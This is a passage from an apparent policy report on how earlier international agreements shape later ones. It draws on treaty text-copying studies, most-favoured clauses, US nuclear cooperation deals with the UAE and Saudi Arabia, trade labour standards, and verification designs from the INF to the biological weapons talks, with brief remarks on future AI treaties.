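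The finding that wealth made no difference is more convincing than the argument that negotiators copy for efficiency. They may reuse a popular clause because it saves effort, but they may also imitate one another without considering efficiency, and Peacock and colleagues accept that it is impossible to separate all these motives fully. Habit is another possibility. Allee and Elsig cite Gulati and Scott's interviews with hundreds of lawyers who draft government bond contracts. The lawyers kept using standard clauses even when they had good reasons to change them and after shocks had cast doubt on what those clauses meant.

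Wealth is also a rough measure of bargaining power. Luxembourg is rich, but it cannot dictate terms as the United States can. When Peacock and colleagues instead measured power by whether a state was among the world's twenty largest economies, they found an effect on labour provisions but not on environmental ones. Their main caveat is that these provisions are mostly vague promises that no one can enforce. A powerful state has little reason to force such wording on a reluctant partner, so power might matter more for binding rules.

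### Serving the powerful

Allee and Elsig's published article gives power a larger role. They argue that copying is most common among governments with little negotiating capacity, which rely on existing templates, and among powerful states that want to spread their rules. Many of the heaviest copiers in the 2015 paper were central and eastern European countries that were building market economies and signed many agreements within a few years. If the weakest and strongest states both copy more than those in between, a test that only separates rich countries from the rest could miss the pattern, because the poorer group would include some of the heaviest copiers. This may partly explain why the two studies disagree, as may the fact that one covers whole treaties and the other covers soft provisions on labour and the environment.

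The best evidence that power influences whose text gets copied comes from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among twelve countries, including the United States and Japan, whose text became public in 2015. Allee and Lugg (2016), in *Who wrote the rules for the Trans-Pacific Partnership?*, compared it with 74 agreements that its members had signed since 1995. Most pairs of those earlier agreements had less than a quarter of their text in common, so the members came to the negotiations with quite different drafting habits.

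On average, nearly 45% of the text of an earlier American agreement reappeared word for word in the new one. The figure was about 33% for Australia, Canada and Peru, and lowest for Mexico, at 24%. The ten agreements that matched most closely were all American. American text was especially common in subjects that mattered to US business, such as financial services, where 68% of the text of the chapters in earlier US agreements reappeared.

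This fits the idea that the strongest party writes the rules, but the wish to save effort could also explain part of it. Australia, Chile, Peru and Singapore had earlier trade agreements with the United States, so they had already accepted much of the American wording. Accepting it again would have been easy and would have spared them two sets of rules for the same trade.

### Who wrote the RCEP investment chapter?

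The United States withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership in 2017, and the other eleven countries kept most of the text in a revised version, the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), signed in 2018. Seven of them also joined the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), a trade agreement among fifteen Asian and Pacific countries, including China. Researchers could therefore see what happened to American wording in a treaty that the United States did not help negotiate.

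*Drafting Investment Law* (Chaisse, Elsig and colleagues, 2022) compared the RCEP's investment chapter, which is about 6,000 words long, with 38 trade agreements and 146 investment treaties that RCEP members had signed since 2005, counting shared runs of at least six words. The closest match was the CPTPP, which contained 42% of the chapter's words. Some of the American drafting in the TPP, the CPTPP's predecessor, had therefore survived the United States' withdrawal, and it had probably reached the RCEP through the countries that belonged to both the RCEP and the CPTPP.

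Agreements that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) negotiated as a group also matched well. Its investment agreement with Hong Kong contained 41% of the chapter, and its trade agreement with Australia and New Zealand 37%. These percentages overlap because the same sentence can appear in several earlier treaties. They measure how much of the new chapter appeared in each old treaty, whereas Allee and Lugg measured how much of each old treaty reappeared in the new one, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

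China's own trade agreements contained on average only 9% of the RCEP chapter, the lowest figure for any member or group in the comparison, although some observers had expected China to dominate the agreement. Chinese investment treaties contained more of the chapter, mainly where China had already agreed the wording with ASEAN. Chaisse and colleagues interpret the results as showing a compromise built around ASEAN's texts, with no single country in control. This is evidence against the idea that the largest economy always supplies the wording.

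Interests still seem to have guided the choice of source. The CPTPP contained 69% of the article that limits the conditions a government can impose on foreign investors, while the agreement between ASEAN, Australia and New Zealand contained only 4%. ASEAN's agreement with Hong Kong was a closer match for articles that protect the host government, such as the one on denying benefits to certain investors. A government that belongs to several earlier agreements can take each clause from whichever one suits it best, so any single agreement constrains the result less as the number of agreements grows.

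### What shared wording leaves out

Text matching misses what negotiators left out of a treaty. The RCEP has no procedure for investors to sue governments before international tribunals, although many earlier investment treaties do. Its members left the question for later talks. That omission may be among the most important decisions in the investment chapter, but it doesn't lower the overlap score. Chaisse and colleagues warn that their method also cannot measure exactly how much of the chapter is new. It also cannot show whether China failed to get its way or was content with other countries' wording.

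Shared wording doesn't prove that two clauses have the same effect either. Changing "shall" to "may" in the invented notification clause removed its legal force but left its score at 82%. Even an exact copy may have less effect if the old treaty was backed by a court or an inspectorate and the new one has neither. Governments may also copy a clause because they don't mean to act on it. In one version of their model, Peacock and colleagues found slightly more copying of environmental provisions when the richest member's greenhouse gas emissions were rising, which would fit a wish to appear concerned without doing much. The result disappeared in several other versions, so it is only weak evidence.

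All this evidence comes from trade agreements, which ministries negotiate routinely, often with several partners at once. Each new text has hundreds of predecessors. There are very few treaties on AI, and none yet sets rules for testing frontier models, though some draft AI treaties already borrow clauses from other fields. Peacock and colleagues leave open whether boilerplate is less common on new issues, where governments have little experience and are less certain about the problem.

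The effort-saving argument gives reasons both for and against expecting later treaties to copy early AI agreements. A clause from the first frontier AI treaty would have no record of interpretation and would fit few countries' domestic laws, so reusing it would save less effort than reusing an old trade clause. But a foreign ministry with no AI specialists would still find it easier to copy that clause than to write its own. If the pattern in labour provisions carried over, copying would be most likely within a few years and between treaties with a member in common, and a gap of ten years would cut the odds of copying by almost 90%.

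## Who gains leverage from a first agreement

The studies of copied text measure how much wording passes from one treaty to the next, but they don't show who benefits. A first agreement can help the state that drafted it, a state that negotiates many similar agreements, a partner entitled to the best terms given to anyone else, or a legislature that treats the early deal as a minimum. A state that refuses to sign can also gain if the others need its consent to maintain the standard.

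### Drafting first and negotiating often

The state that writes the first text chooses the definitions, and anyone who wants different ones has to justify the change, as in the hypothetical inspection talks. This advantage can last even when the drafter is absent, as when American wording appeared in an Asian trade agreement that the United States never joined.

A state that negotiates many agreements has a different advantage. In 1974 the American legal scholar Marc Galanter described the same advantage in litigation. An insurer that is always in court can settle the cases likely to produce a bad ruling and fight the ones likely to produce a good one, while an opponent with a single case cares only about winning it. Similarly, a state that expects to sign ten treaties can accept a poor bargain in the first to get a clause it wants in the other nine.

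The drawback is that later partners will demand the same concessions, which is why State B might have refused a third country 50 inspection days. Some treaties entitle later partners to those concessions.

### How most-favoured clauses work

A most-favoured clause is a promise to offer a party terms as good as those later given to others. The best-known example is Article I of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the 1947 treaty on which the World Trade Organization's rules for goods are based. Apart from exceptions such as free trade areas, a member that cuts its tariff on another country's steel must extend the cut "immediately and unconditionally" to the same steel from every other member, without being asked.

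Suppose that a strong state has treaties with four weaker ones that let it inspect their AI laboratories, and that each treaty contains a most-favoured clause. A fifth state will sign only if it gets ten fewer inspection days a year than the others. The strong state thinks that a treaty with the fifth state is worth giving up 30 inspection days in total. Its cost is

cost = c × (1 + p × n)

where c is the size of the concession, n is the number of earlier partners with a clause, and p is the share of them that will actually obtain the same concession.

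| Earlier partners' rights | p | Cost in inspection days | Does the strong state agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No most-favoured clause | 0 | 10 | Yes |
| Right to ask for consultations | 0.25 | 20 | Yes |
| Automatic extension | 1 | 50 | No |

With automatic clauses, the earlier partners gain nothing directly, because the fifth state never gets the better terms. They are still protected from being worse off than a rival. The strong state gains a believable excuse for refusing the fifth state, which loses out. A clause that only lets a partner ask for consultations gives that partner a weaker guarantee and does less to deter the strong state from offering better terms to others.

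A clause can also reach further than the states that drafted it expected. The treaty between Argentina and Spain required investors to spend 18 months in local courts before going to international arbitration. Emilio Maffezini, an Argentine investor in Spain, wanted to skip that step in his case against the Spanish government, and Spain's treaty with Chile didn't require it. In 2000 a tribunal allowed him to rely on the Chilean terms through the most-favoured-nation clause in the Argentine treaty. Another tribunal refused a similar request in a case against Bulgaria in 2005, and many later treaties state that the clause doesn't cover procedures for settling disputes.

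### The Emirates give up enrichment

American companies can sell nuclear reactors and fuel abroad only if the United States has a cooperation agreement with the buyer's government, known as a 123 agreement after a section of the US Atomic Energy Act. The Act sets nine conditions for these agreements, so every partner starts from terms that the United States has largely fixed in advance. The conditions do not require a partner to give up enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, which have civilian uses but can also produce material for a bomb.

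The United Arab Emirates (UAE) gave up enrichment and reprocessing anyway. It had announced the policy in a 2008 white paper, and it signed a first version of its agreement with the United States in January 2009. The two governments then reopened the text, mainly to add an explicit ban, according to the White House's *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009). Under Article 7 of the final version, the UAE may not have enrichment or reprocessing facilities on its territory. If it breaks the ban, the United States can stop cooperating and demand the return of what it supplied. No partner had accepted such an obligation in a 123 agreement before, and President Obama told Congress that the agreement could serve as a model for other countries in the region.

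In return, the UAE obtained a most-favoured clause modelled on one in a 1981 agreement between the United States and Egypt. The United States confirmed that its terms for the UAE would be "no less favorable in scope and effect" than those for any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. If another such state gets better terms, the UAE can ask for details, and then for consultations on amending its own agreement. Any amendment needs both governments' consent, so the United States can refuse to match the better terms.

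A State Department spokesman called the agreement the "gold standard" in 2010, according to the Arms Control Association's *UAE Still Committed to Nuclear Pact* (2016). The phrase now usually means the ban on enrichment and reprocessing, often together with the Additional Protocol, which gives International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites. The Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, said in 2016 that his country had adopted the standard "particularly to be used as a model going forward".

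Few states followed the model. Taiwan accepted a binding ban in an agreement that took effect in 2014, but Vietnam's agreement of the same year contained only a statement of intent. The 2015 agreement with South Korea allowed enrichment if a joint commission approved it.

The UAE's own commitment also came into doubt in 2015, when the United States and other powers reached a deal that let Iran enrich uranium under strict limits. Ed Royce, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Al Otaiba had told him the UAE no longer felt bound. According to CBS News, Royce also quoted the ambassador as saying that America's friends would now want the right its "worst enemy" had won. The most-favoured clause probably didn't apply, since it covers terms granted in a peaceful nuclear cooperation agreement, and the Iran deal settled a dispute over Iran's programme. The UAE got no new terms, and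 Al Otaiba said the following year that it did not plan to change its position.

### Saudi Arabia holds out

Saudi Arabia never accepted the model. The Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* quotes the Saudi energy minister saying in 2019, "We want to go for the full cycle", from producing uranium to enriching and using it. Talks with Washington lasted more than a decade and stalled over enrichment, reprocessing and the Additional Protocol.

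The 2009 agreement may not have caused that delay. The United States had opposed the spread of enrichment technology for decades, and its campaign for the Additional Protocol also predates the gold standard, as the Arms Control Association (2026) notes in a review of the Saudi deal. But the UAE agreement made a Saudi exception harder to defend, because a neighbour that wanted reactors had accepted the conditions.

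American politicians of both parties used the comparison. After the American and Saudi governments announced a framework in November 2025, Jim Risch and Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said that any Saudi agreement should meet the gold standard. In March, seven senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 4243* (2026), which would let a Saudi agreement take effect only if Congress voted for it.

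The energy ministers signed an agreement in July 2026 that did not meet the standard. The table compares it with the Emirati one.

| Subject | UAE, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment at home | Banned | Possible if both governments agree after a two-year study; up to 5% at first, and up to 20% after a further study |
| Reprocessing at home | Banned | No ban |
| Additional Protocol | Must be in force before US exports begin | Not required |
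| Extra inspections | Across the country, under the Additional Protocol | At sites used for cooperation with the United States |

Under the Saudi agreement, the United States might supply the enrichment technology, which it has never done for a state without nuclear weapons. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment alone or with another partner after ten years if the study's findings are against it. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, nevertheless said the agreement upheld "the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation".

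Saudi Arabia had leverage because it could turn down an American deal. Geo News' *US, Saudi Arabia reach landmark civil nuclear power deal* (2026) reported that the kingdom had long said it could buy from China or Russia instead. The United States wanted the reactor contracts, which were worth tens of billions of dollars. In the Atlantic Council's *What to know about the new US-Saudi nuclear deal*, Jennifer Gordon thinks the only real question was which supplier the kingdom would choose, and that American involvement at least brings some influence over the programme. Matthew Kroenig, in the same collection, would still refuse to allow enrichment, since the United States has denied it to "friends and enemies alike".

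Saudi Arabia's threat to go elsewhere may have been weaker than it sounded. The Arms Control Association notes that neither Russia nor China has supplied it with enrichment technology, and that both belong to the main group of nuclear suppliers, whose guidelines discourage doing so. Russia also prefers to sell fuel for the lifetime of its reactors, so it has a commercial reason not to help customers make their own. But Saudi Arabia only needed Washington to take the threat seriously. Allison Minor, another Atlantic Council expert, says the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 also helped Saudi Arabia, because Washington wanted to reassure an uneasy partner.

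The administration sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August. Critics again compared it with the 2009 agreement. Menton (2026) asked whether the deal was moving from the gold standard to a "gilded" one, and urged Congress to ask whether its unusual features served American interests. Representative Brad Sherman said the first Trump administration had itself insisted on the gold standard, and called on both parties to reject the deal. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, wanted it renegotiated to bar enrichment and reprocessing and to require the Additional Protocol.

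They had obtained none of this by early December. Such an agreement takes effect after 90 days of congressional session unless both chambers vote to block it. The president can veto that vote, and FDD (2026), the same think tank, called the two-thirds majorities needed to override him "a remote prospect". Risch, who had asked for the gold standard in 2025, said after the signing that the deal stood to benefit both countries.

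In *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published on 3 December, AGSI, a think tank on the Gulf states, expected the agreement to come into force later that month. The Democrats won both chambers in November, and the new Congress could still make the agreement difficult to carry out, for example by attaching conditions to exports. President Trump also says that the deal will go ahead only if Saudi Arabia joins the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. A US official repeated this condition in The Straits Times' *Trump sends Saudi nuclear deal to Congress*, but it is unrelated to the gold standard and does not appear in the agreement.

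The Saudi terms may now become the reference for other states. AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobby group, and the Arms Control Association both note that the UAE could ask to reopen its own agreement. It would have a good case, because it accepted a flat ban on enrichment and Saudi Arabia has a route to it. The United States could reply that it has only promised the Saudis a study, or that the Saudis accepted duties the UAE did not, such as working with an agreed list of suppliers. The UAE might also struggle to find out what the Saudis got, because its right to details is subject to American law and to any agreement with the other state. The Saudi deal also comes with two confidential letters.

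Iran has no such clause but can make the same argument. Salem, Shalev and Gharagozlou (2026), in *Saudi-US nuclear deal sparks fear of arms race across the Middle East*, quote an Iranian interior ministry spokesman who accused America of "a history of discrimination" over who may have a nuclear programme. Trump has suggested he wants Iran to stop enriching uranium for 15 to 20 years, while Saudi Arabia might be allowed to start after two years. According to Al-Monitor's *Saudi nuclear deal adds new wrinkle if Iran talks resume* (2026), the deal could give Tehran new leverage. It is unknown whether it will, because Iran would first have to return to talks.

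### Labour rights in the US–Jordan trade agreement

Congress had far more success with a precedent from trade. When the United States, Canada and Mexico concluded the North American Free Trade Agreement in the early 1990s, they put labour rights in a separate agreement with weaker penalties. American trade unions and many Democrats wanted labour rights in the main text, enforced in the same way as tariffs. They got this in the free trade agreement the Clinton administration signed with Jordan in October 2000.

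Article 6 imposed modest obligations. Each country would "strive to ensure" that its law protected internationally recognised labour rights, and would not persistently fail to enforce its own labour laws "in a manner affecting trade". But either government could take a complaint through the agreement's ordinary dispute procedure and, if that failed, retaliate. Trade between the two countries was tiny, so the argument in Washington was mostly about what the next agreements would contain.

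Republicans who opposed linking trade to labour rights worried that the agreement with Jordan would set a precedent. George W. Bush's administration inherited the agreement and did not change its text, but in July 2001 the two governments exchanged letters saying they did not expect to use the dispute procedure in a way that blocked trade. Congress approved the agreement that summer and autumn. Jordan mainly wanted access to the American market, so it had little reason to object to the labour clause or the letters.

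Democrats then began to demand the "Jordan standard". They had bargaining power because each trade agreement needed votes in Congress. In 2002 the House gave the president new authority to negotiate trade agreements by just three votes, and the law made Jordan's duty to enforce domestic labour law a negotiating objective. Democrats thought the 2003 agreements with Chile and Singapore fell short of the standard, because only that one labour duty was enforceable and the usual penalty was a capped fine. The agreement with Central America and the Dominican Republic had the same weakness. Sander Levin and Charles Rangel, leading House Democrats on trade, opposed it as a step back from Jordan, and the House passed it in 2005 by 217 votes to 215.

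After the Democrats won control of Congress in 2006, the administration accepted their demand for stronger labour terms in May 2007. Agreements with Peru, Colombia, Panama and South Korea would require each country to adopt and maintain core labour rights in law, which was more than Jordan had accepted, and would enforce those rights in the same way as commercial terms. The Jordan agreement had given the Democrats a specific demand and evidence that a trading partner would sign it, but for six years that was not enough to overcome a hostile majority in Congress.

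Workers gained less than the campaigners did. American unions complained in 2006 about abuses in Jordan's garment factories, but the United States never opened a formal dispute. It brought its first case against Guatemala, under the Central American agreement. In 2017 the panel found that Guatemala had failed to enforce the law for some workers. It still ruled against the United States because it found that the United States had not proved a sustained failure "in a manner affecting trade", a requirement repeated from the Jordan agreement.

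### Submarine fuel and an unused exemption

States can also dispute a precedent before it is set. Under AUKUS, a defence partnership with the United Kingdom and the United States announced in 2021, Australia is to acquire submarines whose reactors run on highly enriched uranium. The IAEA normally checks all the nuclear material in a country without nuclear weapons, but its inspectors can't easily check the fuel in a submarine at sea.

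Article 14 of Australia's safeguards agreement lets the state withdraw nuclear material from normal safeguards while using it for a military purpose other than weapons, such as propulsion. The state must first make an arrangement with the IAEA about how long this will last and what it will report. The article comes from a model text of the early 1970s, and no state had used it when Australia opened formal talks in March 2023. Canada came close in the late 1980s but cancelled its planned submarines.

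Nearly every state without nuclear weapons, including Iran, has the same article in its own agreement. Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it planned to develop naval reactors. A loose arrangement for Australia could help such a state remove uranium from inspection by citing plans for a submarine, while a strict one would give the IAEA terms to insist on. Australia has said it will receive its reactors as sealed units and will not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel for the programme. The three AUKUS governments present these commitments as a high standard for others.

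China is trying to prevent the precedent by warning that it would be dangerous. It argues that Article 14 was never meant to cover weapons-grade material supplied by a nuclear-armed state, and that all IAEA members should settle the question by consensus, which would give China a veto. China has got the IAEA's Board of Governors to debate the issue repeatedly, but it has not secured the consensus process or stopped the talks. In September 2022 it withdrew a draft resolution against AUKUS because too few members supported it.

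Brazil wants the exemption to work because it has been developing a nuclear-powered submarine since the late 1970s. It began talks with the IAEA in 2022 under a similar article in an agreement it shares with Argentina. A finished Australian arrangement would help Brazil by confirming that naval fuel is a legitimate use, but Australia's terms could be awkward. Brazil enriches its own uranium and has no Additional Protocol, so it could not offer sealed foreign reactors or a promise not to enrich. Brazilian officials stress that their article provides for "special procedures" and, unlike Australia's, does not refer to suspending safeguards, so they have a reason to ask for separate treatment if they dislike the Australian model.

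Neither country had announced a completed arrangement by the end of 2025, so China and Brazil did not have what they each wanted. By then South Korea had won American approval to build nuclear-powered submarines, which gave it an interest in the terms too.

### When a weaker party gains

The rules for approving the later agreement matter more than how often people cite the earlier one. A trade agreement needs a majority of those voting in the House of Representatives, so 218 opponents can defeat it if every member votes. Blocking a nuclear cooperation agreement over a veto would take 290 representatives and 67 senators. The gold standard had supporters in both parties, but they would have needed 72 more House votes to block an agreement than supporters of the Jordan standard did. A small state with allies in the stronger state's legislature therefore gains most where an agreement fails unless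 the legislature approves it.

The weaker party also needs a tolerable alternative to signing. Saudi Arabia could plausibly wait or buy elsewhere, while the UAE in 2009 wanted a quick start and had already renounced enrichment as policy. The UAE gained goodwill and a nuclear industry by going first, but it had given up its best bargaining chip before it knew what its neighbours would get.

A most-favoured clause can make up for this if the weaker party can find out about the better terms and claim them without the stronger party's permission. If the clause only provides for a consultation, its value depends roughly on how much political damage the stronger party would suffer by refusing. For Washington, that damage may be high if the weaker party hosts American forces, and close to zero if it is a state Washington can ignore.

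An appeal to precedent is weaker when the new case differs from the earlier one, as in the inspection talks. Brazil can cite the Australian arrangement to show that naval fuel is acceptable, but this invites a comparison on every point, including those where Brazil offers less. The stronger side may also try to block such appeals in advance with a no-precedent clause, which states that an agreement is not to serve as a model.

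Finally, a holdout gains only while the stronger state still cares about the standard. The Trump administration is seeking some 20 nuclear deals around the world, according to a document reported by the Associated Press (via PBS). A government that wanted the enrichment ban in all of them would have had reason to offer Saudi Arabia generous terms for accepting it, because each later partner would otherwise cite the exception. Once the administration was willing to drop the ban, Saudi Arabia could keep enrichment open to negotiation without giving anything in return, and the next partner's negotiations will start from that position.

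## When earlier treaties guided later ones and when they misled them

In the disputes over reactors and labour rights, people cited an earlier agreement to argue about who should concede what. Negotiators also model new treaties on old ones, and a design that worked on one problem can fail on another. Governments have borrowed designs from treaties on the ozone layer, medium-range missiles and chemical weapons, and have repeatedly returned to one list of voluntary norms for cyberspace. The results range from fifteen years of working inspections to a draft treaty that never opened for signature.

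### From the ozone layer to the climate

In 1985 governments met in Vienna to protect the ozone layer but could not agree to cut chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the industrial gases that scientists suspected of destroying it. The European Community and Japan thought the evidence too weak. The resulting ozone convention set up joint research and left any cuts to later agreements, called protocols. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required a 50 per cent cut in CFCs over about ten years, and in 1990 its parties agreed to phase them out by 2000. In *Is the Ozone Depletion Regime a Model for an Emerging Regime*, Lang (1991), who had chaired both ozone conferences, traced this two-step design to a 1979 convention on cross-border air pollution.

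Climate officials adopted the design before their own talks had begun. In *Legal and Institutional Mechanisms*, Rochon, Attard and Beetham told the UN's climate science panel in 1990 that a climate convention should generally follow the format of the ozone one. They suggested reusing its dispute rules, which let states choose arbitration or the International Court of Justice and otherwise required conciliation ending in a recommendation. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which governments signed in 1992, has the same rules, with several sentences almost unchanged.

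Both treaties required less of developing countries, but in different ways. UNFCCC's *Possible Features of a Protocol or Another Legal Instrument* (1996), a review that the climate convention's secretariat prepared for negotiators, described the ozone rule. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and halons (related gases used in fire extinguishers) per person a year could delay the cuts by ten years. They still had to make the cuts eventually, and a country whose use grew too quickly lost the delay.

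The climate convention used a fixed list instead. Its Annex I named the countries that belonged to the OECD in 1992, along with Russia and other former communist states in Europe. These countries were to aim for 1990 emission levels by 2000. All others had only general duties, with no threshold or date at which they would have to do more.

Governments carried the 1992 list of countries, Annex I, into the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. When they launched the talks in Berlin in 1995, they agreed not to introduce new commitments for countries outside Annex I. According to *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol* (Depledge, 2000), New Zealand proposed at Kyoto that such commitments be negotiated later, which led to heated exchanges, and negotiators deleted a draft article on voluntary commitments. The new binding targets went into Annex B. McGivern, a legal adviser to the Canadian delegation, noted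 that this annex largely reproduced the 1992 list.

The list was already out of date. Mexico had joined the OECD in 1994 and South Korea in 1996, but neither received a target. Turkey, though much poorer than South Korea, was on the list and spent years trying to leave it, while Kazakhstan asked to join. Both requests were still on the agenda in 2001, according to the UNFCCC. That year's conference freed Turkey from the duty to fund poorer countries but kept it in Annex I. In *The road less travelled*, Depledge (2009) blamed such difficulties partly on onerous procedures and contentious politics.

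The climate treaties did not adopt several parts of the Montreal Protocol. Montreal barred its parties from trading the controlled chemicals with countries that had not joined. Robert Reinstein, who negotiated for the United States on both ozone and climate, told the oral-history archive ADST that the ban was meant to show countries such as South Korea that they would not profit from staying out. By his account, everybody eventually joined, so the restrictions never had to be imposed. Montreal's parties can also tighten limits on substances the protocol already covers by a two-thirds vote, which binds the minority too. Kyoto required a country's written consent to change its target.

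The Montreal Protocol also has a standing panel of technical experts, many from industry, who judge which substitutes are ready. Garnak (2008), in *May the Second Best Win*, listed the panel among the lessons climate negotiators had yet to consider. Eight years later, the Belfer Center's *Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* proposed a similar body for the climate regime.

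Kyoto fared badly. In July 1997, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that bound the United States without new commitments from developing countries in the same period. The Clinton administration signed Kyoto anyway but never asked the Senate to approve it. Policy Exchange complained in *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009) that some countries had met their targets with "little effort and a lot of luck", while Canada and New Zealand had greatly increased their emissions without consequences. Canada later withdrew. Macey (2022) recounts in *The Road to Durban and Beyond* that by 2005, when Kyoto required its parties to start discussing the next round of targets, developed countries were trying to include developing countries' emissions.

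The model changed gradually. At Copenhagen in 2009, large developing countries agreed to submit their own pledges, and under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country sets its own target. *Politicization conflicts in global climate governance* says that Paris softened the division between annexes but kept a central role for emissions trading. The agreement also remains under the 1992 convention and uses its annual conference. Almost every country joined, but the United States left on 27 January 2026, according to *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World*. Countries' pledges still fall well short of the agreement's temperature goal.

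Scholars disagree about how far the ozone treaty misled climate negotiators. Nicholas Chan, in an article for the University of Oxford (2012), argued that the Montreal Protocol's success left them with two unhelpful habits. One was to seek universal participation from the start, which brought in many countries with negligible emissions. The other was to set overall targets and timetables. The political scientist David Victor thought these too rigid for climate change and attributed their use to a "herd mentality" among diplomats.

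But the diplomats knew that the problems differed. Lang pointed out in 1991 that only a few countries made CFCs, that substitutes were in sight, and that the chemical industry could absorb the cost. Fossil fuels powered whole economies, and some countries might even gain from a warmer climate. He still expected the climate regime to follow the ozone one, but much more slowly. The division between rich and poor countries was also reasonable, since industrialised countries had produced most past emissions. The damage came from copying that division without the Montreal Protocol's threshold and ten-year limit.

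### From medium-range to long-range missiles

For most of the Cold War, Soviet governments treated foreign inspectors as spies. In December 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side's inspectors could count the other's missiles, watch their destruction and return at short notice. Each side could also station inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for up to 13 years. The Arms Control Association's *Looking Back* quotes a description of the system's "unparalleled intrusiveness".

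The two governments reused much of this in START I, the July 1991 treaty that cut their long-range nuclear weapons. They kept short-notice inspections, permanent monitoring at missile plants, and a joint commission for disputes. The commission's rules drew most directly on those of its INF counterpart, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*. INF negotiators had settled even small practical matters, such as making inspectors' visas valid for at least 24 months, as the protocol text published by the Federation of American Scientists shows.

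American officials planned from the start to use the INF inspections as a precedent for START. In 1988 the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, and the arms negotiator Paul Nitze told senators this, and said the new treaty might include some form of "anytime, anywhere" inspection, according to notes published by the Federation of American Scientists. The United States had already retreated from that idea in 1987, when the Soviets seemed ready to accept it and American agencies realised that Soviet inspectors could ask to enter the agencies' own secret sites. START did not include it. The treaty allowed inspections for hidden missile production only at listed plants, and elsewhere a government could ask for a visit but the other could refuse.

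START also needed procedures that the INF Treaty lacked. After the INF deadline, a single banned missile proved a violation, but START allowed each side thousands of warheads, so inspectors had to count them. Negotiators therefore added inspections to check how many warheads a missile carried. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* lists 18 sections and 12 annexes in the resulting inspection protocol.

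The 1988 Los Angeles Times article *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* called on-site inspection "overrated and potentially mischievous". It argued that success with the INF Treaty, a total ban on missiles of little military importance, could create unwarranted confidence. The warning was reasonable, but the added counting procedures largely addressed it.

START survived the dissolution of the Soviet Union, which came five months after the signing. Inspections under existing treaties at first continued as before, according to the Federation of American Scientists. START entered into force in 1994 and ran for its full fifteen years. Harahan records in *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* that the American inspection agency founded for the INF Treaty grew to 760 people between 1991 and 1994 as new treaties added work.

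The next treaty, New START, took effect in 2011. It kept inspections but dropped permanent monitoring at missile plants. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues suggest in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) that the reasons were cost and greater trust. Russia had also come to see the monitoring as one-sided, because it was still building new missiles and the United States was not. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. New START expired in February 2026.

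### From chemical to biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, had no inspections and no organisation to enforce it. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, was much stricter. It requires governments to declare relevant chemicals and plants, and any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another, which the accused state cannot refuse. It also created an organisation with its own inspectors, which Wasil and colleagues note was modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

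In 1995 members of the biological convention began negotiating a protocol to add what the 1972 text lacked. The chairman's draft of early 2001 was about 200 pages long, and its main parts resembled those of the chemical treaty. It provided for declarations, visits to declared sites, investigations of suspected violations, and an organisation with a conference, an executive council and technical staff.

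The draft was also weaker than the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its routine visits were meant to encourage accurate declarations, not to verify that a site was free of weapons work. Its council would have had to approve any investigation of a suspect facility, while a challenge inspection under the Convention goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it.

These changes could not remove the main difference between chemical and biological weapons. An army needs tonnes of a chemical agent, so inspectors can compare what enters a plant with what leaves it. But bacteria multiply, so someone can destroy a stock and regrow it from a small sample. The equipment used to grow them also makes vaccines, and drug companies worried that inspectors would learn the strains and processes their products depended on.

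The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the draft would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. He added that the approach used for other weapons did not work for biological ones. That December, the United States asked to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the group never met again. The convention still has no inspections, though in 2022 its members set up a working group whose subjects include verification.

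Mahley's argument implies that the chemical treaty had misled everyone else. Supporters of the draft replied that it was meant to make cheating riskier by creating more chances to catch a cheat in a lie, and was never meant to account for every microbe. They also pointed out that negotiators had weakened several provisions to satisfy Washington. The Bush administration disliked multilateral limits in general and had rejected Kyoto four months earlier, so it might have turned down even a draft with a quite different design. The chemical treaty's poor fit with biological weapons gave it a respectable reason to refuse, and the Clinton administration and the American drug industry had shared some of the same doubts.

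### Cyber norms without a treaty

Under the UN's eleven norms of 2015, states should, among other things, not let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations, not attack emergency response teams, and report vulnerabilities responsibly. The expert group behind the norms first met in 2004 and, according to the Indian Express article, spent a decade establishing that international law applies in cyberspace at all. Talks in the successor group broke down in 2017 over self-defence and the laws of war.

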